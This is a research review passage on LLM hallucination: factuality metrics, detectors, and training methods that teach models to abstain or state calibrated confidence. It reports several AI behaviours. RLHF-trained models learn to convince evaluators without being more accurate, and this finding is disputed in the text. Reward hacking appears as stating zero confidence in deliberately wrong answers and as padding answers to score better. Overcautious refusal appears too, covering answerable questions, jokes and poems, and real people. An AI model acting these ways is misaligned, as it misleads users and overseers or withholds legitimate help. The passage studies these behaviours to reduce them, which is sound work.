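Models pad their answers even without being told to. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, 36% to 46% of the biographies from each model that wrote at length contained true claims irrelevant to the request. They had trained one of these models with a reward based mainly on the share of supported claims. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, an early version wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual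 part of the reward.

Removing irrelevant claims lowered the scores by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general questions. These drops are probably too large, because the automatic filter also removed relevant claims. When the two human judges agreed about a claim's relevance, they confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals but 99% of the claims it kept.

### Refusals and length

A score based on the share of supported claims also depends on what happens when a model doesn't answer. Suppose Model A answers ten prompts, each time with 20 claims of which 12 are supported. Model B refuses six prompts and makes ten claims on each of the other four, with seven supported. The ranking depends on the rule:

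| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals left out, as in the original FActScore | 60% | 70% |
| Refusals counted as fully supported | 60% | 88% |
| Refusals counted as zero | 60% | 28% |
| Supported claims in total | 120 | 28 |
| Unsupported claims in total | 80 | 12 |

Model B's 88% is the average of six refusals scored at 100% and four answers scored at 70%. Someone who wants as few errors as possible may well prefer Model B, but the average doesn't show that it provides less than a quarter as much supported information as Model A. *Stick to What You Know* counts refusals as fully supported. Its Recall Rewrite model refused about half the biographies and scores 76% by that rule, although only 56% of the claims it made were supported. The study reports the number of refusals and supported claims beside the score, so readers can see the difference.

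The number of claims matters even when a model never refuses. In Min and colleagues' second set of biographies, Alpaca 7B answered all 500 requests with about 17 claims each, and automatic scoring rated around 40% of those claims as supported. Vicuna 7B, a LLaMA model trained on ChatGPT's answers, scored about the same but made about 46 claims per answer. A typical Vicuna biography therefore contained roughly 27 unsupported claims and 18 supported ones, compared with 10 and 7 in a typical Alpaca biography.

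SAFE and VeriScore reward length up to a point. For an answer with *T* claims of which *S* are supported, they calculate

P = *S*/*T*, R = min(*S*/*K*, 1), F1@*K* = 2PR/(P + R).

*K* is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer, and an answer with no supported claims scores zero. With *K* = 10, Model A averages 75% and Model B 28%. With *K* = 20, the same answers average 60% and 19%.

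Published scores also depend on *K*. On LongFact, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with *K* = 64 and 66.4 with *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with *K* = 64 because it made fewer supported claims. VeriScore sets *K* at the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, so adding a model that makes many claims can raise *K* and lower the other models' scores. In Amatya and colleagues' data, one model's score on the same biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33 as *K* rose from 5 to 29.

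Very short answers cause the opposite problem. One model in the same study replied to requests for biographies with about three words. Its average share of supported claims was the highest of any model, 37%, but its F1 score was only 0.04. On general questions, most of its replies contained no checkable claim, so the average share was 10% if those replies counted as zero and 78% if they were left out.

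### Comparing repeated answers

Some detectors need no outside evidence. They ask the model the same question many times, on the assumption that it will contradict itself when it doesn't know the answer. Semantic entropy, one of the best-known methods, groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If a model names Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital six times out of ten and Dodoma four times, H is 0.67. If all ten answers agree, H is zero. A detector flags an answer when H is high.

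*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy reached 0.80 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on questions that depend more on reasoning, and it required 32 sampled answers per question and about a thousand comparisons between them. A probe that reads the model's internal activity just once per question reached 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.68 on the reasoning questions, but it needed training on answers already labelled right or wrong.

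The assumption fails when a model repeats the same error. Ten answers of "Dar es Salaam" have zero entropy, just like ten answers of "Dodoma". Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors, across four models and two sets of questions. On the repeated errors it fell to 0.36–0.54, no better than chance and sometimes clearly worse. As models grew from 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters, the varying errors became much less common but the repeated ones did not.

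This is a serious weakness for instruction-tuned models in particular, because Huang and colleagues often saw these models repeat their confident errors. Semantic entropy would also miss a mistake that a student model has thoroughly learned from its teacher.

Tan and colleagues improved detection by having a second model read the answer and training a probe on that model's internal activity. Combining this probe with one on the original model raised AUROC on the repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. This works because different models tend to repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. A student's own teacher would probably be a poor second model, because the student may have copied its errors.

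One way to use repeated sampling on a long answer is to turn each claim into a question and ask the model that question several times. Each claim must then make sense on its own, so the splitting errors described above affect this method too.

### Wrong labels in tests of detectors

To test a detector, researchers need answers already labelled true or false. They usually label them automatically by comparing each one with a short reference answer. A common rule uses ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Dodoma" and the model answers "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so the usual balanced form of the score is 2 × 1 × (1/6) ÷ (1 + 1/6), or 0.29. Some published tests count an answer as true only if it scores above 0.3 or 0.5, so they would label this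 true sentence a hallucination.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, identify a related fault that better language understanding doesn't remove. A labeller may check whether the reference supports everything in the answer, when the test is meant to measure whether the answer is true. If the reference is "Dodoma" and a model correctly adds that Dodoma lies in central Tanzania, such a labeller would mark the true answer as a hallucination because the reference doesn't support the addition.

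They had one person label 900 answers from three models, with outside sources allowed, and a second person label 300 of them. The two people agreed with each other far better than any automatic method agreed with the first person. Seven language models served as judges. For most combinations of judge and answering model, rewriting the judge's instructions to ask whether an answer was true rather than whether the reference supported it brought the labels closer to the human ones and reduced the excess of false alarms. More capable judges did not reliably avoid the problem.

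*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that labels based on word overlap systematically make hallucination detectors look better than they are, and that measuring the length of an answer can work as well as complex detection methods. One likely reason is that overlap rules penalise long answers, so a detector that responds to length agrees with the labels whether or not it finds false statements. The study used a language model's judgements as the more trustworthy standard, but such judges also make errors.

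### Confident style and training on human feedback

People who compare whole answers without checking each claim have to rely partly on how the answers sound. That may be why the crowd workers in the Berkeley study rated imitation models so highly. An authoritative tone is a reasonable clue to accuracy when knowledgeable writers use it more often than ignorant ones, but raters can learn almost nothing from it when a student model uses it in nearly every answer.

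Citations can mislead readers in the same way. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a reader who trusted only the cited sentences would have done no better than one who ignored the citations.

Model judges have similar trouble. In Kaplan and colleagues' test with Alpaca's data, the judge's ratings peaked after factual accuracy had begun to fall. Neither that result nor the Berkeley one isolates the effect of confidence, because tuning also changed the format and length of the models' answers. A cleaner experiment would show judges the same false claims in confident and in hesitant wording, with everything else unchanged.

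If raters reward answers that merely sound right, training on their ratings could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., ICLR 2025) makes this claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one experiment, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote computer programs. The paper reports that training made the models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks, and that nobody had intended this effect.

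In a 2026 ICLR blog post, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll disputed the evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had set out to extend the work and found problems in its code. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The trained model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer. The code never gave the reward model the story, so it couldn't reliably reward the right answer either. In their runs of the original code, the trained model chose option A nearly every time or option B nearly every time.

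The critics then repeated the story experiment with a newer base model, Llama 3.1, instead of Llama 2. They gave both the trained model and the reward model the full story, and had the trained model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. To separate the effects of these changes, they also ran the new version with the original shortened stories and uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference in learning. But the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy, which suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or on the way it answered.

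Wen and co-authors replied that they limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators often can't read everything either. The critics answered that the paper never mentions this choice. The critics tested only one version of the story experiment and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. For the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but they did not rerun the training. They also accept the general risk, and say that models trained on feedback from ordinary users have already learned to mislead those users in practice.

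The disputed setup does resemble closed-book training in one way, because a small model often lacks the fact and a rater who doesn't look it up can't tell. The critics' run with shortened stories comes closest to that situation. In that run, the model didn't learn the task, and its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

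## Changing the training so that the model stays within what it knows

If a small model hallucinates partly because its training answers contain facts it doesn't know, removing those facts should make it hallucinate less. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by rewriting the answers in several ways. Others have used rewards to teach models to abstain or to state their confidence accurately. These remedies also test what causes hallucination, but most of them make the model say less, which alone can raise its accuracy score.

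### Training a model on its own answers

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the base model Llama 2 7B write one set of biographies from memory and another with the help of passages from a search. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each set and tested both copies on biographies of 183 people, without giving them any passages.

They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In one version, both answers came from the model's memory, and an automatic fact-checker chose the better one. In the other, the answer written with passages was treated as the better one.

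| Llama 2 7B | Claims supported | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on answers from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on answers written with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers from memory | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, answers written with passages preferred | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

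Training on the more accurate biographies made the model less accurate. This is good evidence for the argument about better-informed teachers, because the teacher and the student were the same model and the main difference was the passages. The effect was only 2 points with supervised fine-tuning but 18 points with DPO. The DPO pairs differed mainly in details that came from the passages, so the model probably learned to supply such details without a source for them.

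FLAME, the full method, applies this lesson to general instructions. A model first picks out the instructions that call for facts. The base model then writes the training answers for those, after seeing up to five similar worked examples. Other instructions, such as a request for a story, keep their human answers. With the much larger Llama 2 70B, FLAME reduced the wrong claims in an average biography from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9.

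A model's own answers can still be false, and they omit anything that the model knows but didn't happen to write. Other methods therefore keep the original answers and remove only some of their claims.

### Dropping the least certain claims

*Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called UNIT. GPT-4o splits each training answer into claims, and a score based on the base model's token probabilities estimates how uncertain the model is about each one. One version drops the most uncertain quarter of the claims and joins the rest into a new answer. Because the cut-off is relative, it removes about a quarter of the claims regardless of how much the model knows.

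They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with human-written answers full of obscure detail. When they increased this data tenfold without removing anything, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. The model went through the data only three times, so stopping early doesn't always prevent the damage. When they removed the uncertain claims, more data made the model more truthful, but a judge told to ignore truthfulness rated its answers less helpful.

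Another version of UNIT keeps the whole answer and adds a list of doubtful claims at the end. The tuned models' lists identified the actual errors little or no better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 50–55%, where chance is 50%. Even the best possible cut-off on the uncertainty score would have reached only about 62%, so the score is a weak indicator of truth.

### Ten answers for every claim

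In August 2026, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues compared these methods with two new ones in *Stick to What You Know*. Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answer, as FLAME does, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones. Recall Rewrite starts from the original human answer and removes the claims that the base model can't recall.

To find those claims, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits the answer and sets aside claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. For each remaining claim it writes five questions, and the base model answers each question twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each of the ten answers implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if

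- at least two of the five questions have an answer that implies it, and
- no more than two of the five questions have an answer that contradicts it.

Suppose the claim is that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania. If the base model answers Dodoma to three of the five questions and Dar es Salaam to the other two, the claim stays in the training answer. If the split is reversed, GPT-5 mini removes the claim when it rewrites the answer. If too little of the answer is left, GPT-5 mini replaces it with a refusal.

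One training answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten of its answers, the base model Qwen 3 4B gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewriter therefore deleted the sentence from the training answer.

The rule can also misjudge what the model knows. For example, one claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but three questions got an answer that named the wrong city, so the rule counted the claim as unknown. A nearly identical claim passed because its questions mentioned that the capital had moved from Kraków. About a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers clearly implied them.

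### More accurate biographies and fewer of them

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 instructions from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. According to the recall rule, the model didn't know 21% of the claims that required stored knowledge. After training, they asked for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The last column below follows from the two before it:

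| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | about 9,800 |
| UNIT, uncertain claims dropped | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | about 2,000 |

FLAME brought no gain in a test that covered only its supervised stage. The method trains a model on its own answers, and the 4-billion-parameter model in the test probably writes more false ones than the 70-billion-parameter model in the original study. Evidence Rewrite, which filters out false claims, did better.

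Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but much of its improvement came from refusing to answer. For the 248 people whom both models described, the standard model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims about these people therefore rose from 49% to 56%. About 12 points of the 20-point improvement in the table come from declining to write about people on whom the standard model did badly, and about 8 come from more accurate answers about the others.

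UNIT arguably struck the better balance. It kept almost all the supported claims and removed nearly a third of the unsupported ones, with hardly any refusals. If a supported claim earns one point, Recall Rewrite scores higher than UNIT only when an unsupported claim loses more than about 0.6 points. The penalty should surely be higher than that for medical advice, but it may not need to be for a list of film recommendations.

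These results fit the idea that standard training teaches a model to guess. They don't rule out that it also damages the model's knowledge of old facts, since removing new facts from the training data should prevent that too. But the Recall Rewrite model stated fewer true facts about the same people than the standard model did, and its advantage came from leaving out false claims. If the standard model's main problem were lost knowledge, one would expect the Recall Rewrite model to state more true facts.

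The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 showed the same pattern. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims in its biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%, and refusals from 3 to 120. The official OLMo 3 model, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning, did better on biographies: 51.8% of its claims were supported, and it made 4,860 supported claims, compared with 3,730 for the Recall Rewrite version. The official Qwen 3 model refused about as often as its Recall Rewrite version but made more than twice as many supported claims. Both official models had far more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the later training stages.

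### Changing only the share of known claims

Recall Rewrite changes several things at once, including the number of refusals in the training data. Becker and colleagues therefore built three datasets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The datasets differ in the share of known claims among the claims that require stored knowledge. They tested the models on biographies and on WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places and things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

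| Known claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Supported, biographies | Supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

Training only on known claims clearly helped. But the models trained on 50% and 0% known claims scored almost the same, so the harm doesn't grow steadily with the share of unknown claims. The model trained on the original human answers, with 79% known claims, scored even lower on biographies, at 36.0%, although that dataset had more examples and lacked the 302 added refusals.

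The refusals may explain the jump. The 100% dataset contains answers where the model knows the facts and refusals where it often doesn't. The other datasets also contain confident answers full of claims the model doesn't know, so the refusals no longer match the gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues likewise found that randomly placed abstentions don't teach a model when to abstain. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals in the ordinary Recall Rewrite data from 302 to 100 in a separate set of runs, the share of supported claims in biographies dropped from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below the share for UNIT.

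The number of claims per answer varied between the training sets, because unknown claims are rarer than known ones. The best-scoring model was trained on the longest answers. Longer answers usually contain more errors, so the extra length probably didn't produce the gain, but the test can't rule that out. The test also covers only one base model and one dataset.

### False refusals and the rewriter's mistakes

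Most of the biography refusals were justified. The standard model answered 248 of the 252 refused requests, and in 224 cases fewer than 40% of its claims were true. When asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, it invented a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. On WildHalu, however, 8 of the 55 refusals were for subjects that the standard model described mostly correctly, including a blood thinner about which it made 21 claims, all correct.

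The drawback is clearer in a set of questions that have answerable and unanswerable versions, where the unanswerable versions contain invented words. The Recall Rewrite model refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% for the standard model. But its precision implies that it also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, compared with 24% for the standard model.

Some of this caution comes from the rewriter, GPT-5 mini, which turned 302 training answers into refusals. In 114 of these, the probing had removed no more than a quarter of the claims that needed stored knowledge, and in seven it had removed none. One of those seven was a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today could have eaten a pizza. The trained model then refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for things such as jokes and poems. On prompts without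 refusals, it did as well as the standard model.

The method therefore depends on a strong model at every step except answering the probing questions. That model can introduce its own biases. It also sometimes rewrote more than it should have, and in one case replaced working code with a different version. Processing the 3,468 examples cost only $44, but modern instruction datasets are far larger. Self-distillation and training only the attention parts both protect old facts without requiring anyone to find out which claims are new to the model.

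### Training on "I don't know"

For short questions, developers can simply replace the answers the model lacks with "I don't know", as Kang and colleagues did. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared this with other kinds of training on four sets of factual questions. They drew 256 answers to each training question from the model and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was correct. The table gives average results without search, and the remaining answers are abstentions:

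| Training | Qwen2.5-7B right | Wrong | Llama 3.1 8B right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the public chat model | 22.7% | 61.4% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Correct answers to every question | 21.3% | 78.7% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| "I don't know" to unknown questions | 9.8% | 11.3% | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as neutral | 18.6% | 12.9% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

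Supervised training on correct answers eliminated abstention and made both models right less often. Training on "I don't know" removed most of Qwen's false answers, but also more than half of its right ones.

The best balance came from reinforcement learning with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The training method compares several answers to the same question, which makes abstaining more likely when the other answers are wrong and less likely when some are right. Llama kept nearly all its right answers and made fewer than half as many false statements. Even so, right answers exceeded wrong ones by only about 6 points for Qwen and 10 for Llama, while a model that always abstained would score zero.

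*KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards like this one can also make a model abstain too much early in training. Weak models often produce groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstentions always score higher. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, there is nothing left to compare, so learning stops. *TIAR* (2026) proposes adjusting the training to the difficulty of each question instead of setting the risk by hand.

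The reward also has to cover facts the model does know. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze trained Qwen3-8B to doubt questions about invented researchers and to answer questions about famous ones. In early attempts, the model increasingly denied knowing real people when the two kinds of question were unequal in number and the reward had no upper limit. Balancing the data and aiming for the typical score of a good answer, instead of the highest score, prevented this.

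### When reinforcement learning increases guessing

Wei and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the share of false answers by 9 to 10 percentage points when it treated abstaining as an error. The share of correct answers also rose, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would count the training as a success. Kang and colleagues' reward experiment had shown the same incentive on a smaller scale.

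Training on mathematics can also make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) rewarded models only for correct solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after it. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that lacked necessary information, and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to those. With this change, the model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99% of unanswerable questions outside mathematics, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after the usual training.

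This model's accuracy on answerable maths problems fell by up to 7 points. The study didn't include answerable questions of fact, so some of that 99% could reflect a general habit of declining anything that isn't maths. A question nobody can answer is also different from one whose answer a small model lacks. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely learned to refuse unanswerable maths problems from the same mixture. It needed a mixture with about 30% unanswerable problems.

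### Rewarding honest confidence

Abstention training gives a model a single level of caution, but users need different levels for different tasks. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues with a different confidence threshold in each prompt, but the model hardly responded to the threshold and abstained too much even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

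They then had the model state a confidence *p* with each answer and gave it the reward

2*pv* − *p*²,

where *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the average reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. At that point it is *q*², so the model also gains by being right more often. A separate rule can then hide any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold.

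They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on mathematics alone and tested it on SimpleQA. Its accuracy barely changed, from 6.2% to 5.8%, but its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. The model had learned to express more doubt without learning new facts. It was still badly overconfident, and with a confidence threshold of 50% it would have given false answers to at least 40% of the questions.

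Training a model to state calibrated confidence must also reward accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests several rewards on Qwen 3 4B. When the reward depended only on how well confidence matched correctness, calibration error and accuracy both fell below 1%. The simplest way to earn such a reward is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state zero confidence in it. With a reward for correctness added, accuracy rose from 31% before training to 66%, and calibration error fell from 53% to 7%.

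*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) returned to the approach that had failed for Wu and colleagues. Its method, RLEC, trains a model to use a confidence target in the prompt to decide whether to answer, with no separate rule to interpret its stated confidence.

### Preferences and long answers

In a long answer, the choice is usually how much detail to include, and ordinary preference training pushes models towards more. When Lin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama 2 70B follow instructions better, its average biography gained 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones. Training on preferences based only on factual accuracy reduced wrong claims per biography from 26.8 to 23.9, but on general instructions, a judge preferred the ordinary DPO model's answers.

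FLAME's second stage starts from the model that learned from its own answers and trains it on both kinds of preference. The resulting model made 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong claims per biography, compared with 24.6 and 35.0 after ordinary DPO, and the judge rated its answers to general instructions about equally well. Of the methods for long answers described here, only this one reduced false claims without making the model less informative. The result comes from a 70-billion-parameter model and may not hold for a small one.

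Reinforcement learning on long answers involves the same choice. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can raise its share of supported claims by giving less detail. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) therefore combines a check against sources with a list of key points that each answer should cover. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its reward from verified facts that the base model has expressed. This applies the idea behind Evidence Rewrite to rewards and avoids searching the web during training.

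### What search changes for a small model

Unlike these methods, search can give a model facts that it lacks. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models on questions with and without a passage containing the answer. All were much more accurate with the passage, and the smaller ones benefited most. Even with the passage, they did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in their pretraining text, so reading a passage doesn't fully replace stored knowledge.

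Real searches also return irrelevant or mistaken pages. Wei and colleagues repeated their tests with retrieved documents in the prompt:

| Model | Right, without search | Right, with search | Wrong, without search | Wrong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 22.7% | 38.6% | 61.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, neutral reward for abstaining | 18.6% | 37.6% | 12.9% | 14.6% |
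| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 32.1% | 37.7% | 53.1% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neutral reward for abstaining | 31.0% | 44.4% | 20.5% | 18.8% |

With search alone, Llama gave more right answers but no fewer wrong ones, because it abstained less often when it had documents. Adding search to the models that had learned to abstain raised their accuracy by 13 to 19 points, while their false answers stayed about the same. For a small model, search and abstention training therefore work best together.

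A small model may also rely on whatever is in its prompt. *The SMeL Test* (2025) put an answer from an unreliable source in the prompt and told models to ignore that source. Gemma 3 4B still answered instead of abstaining at least 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 89–96% of the time. Some much larger models did no better.

If the model decides when to search, it has to recognise when it might be wrong. A model that confidently gives Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital would have no reason to look it up. Developers can avoid the problem by running a search for every factual question, but this makes answers slower.
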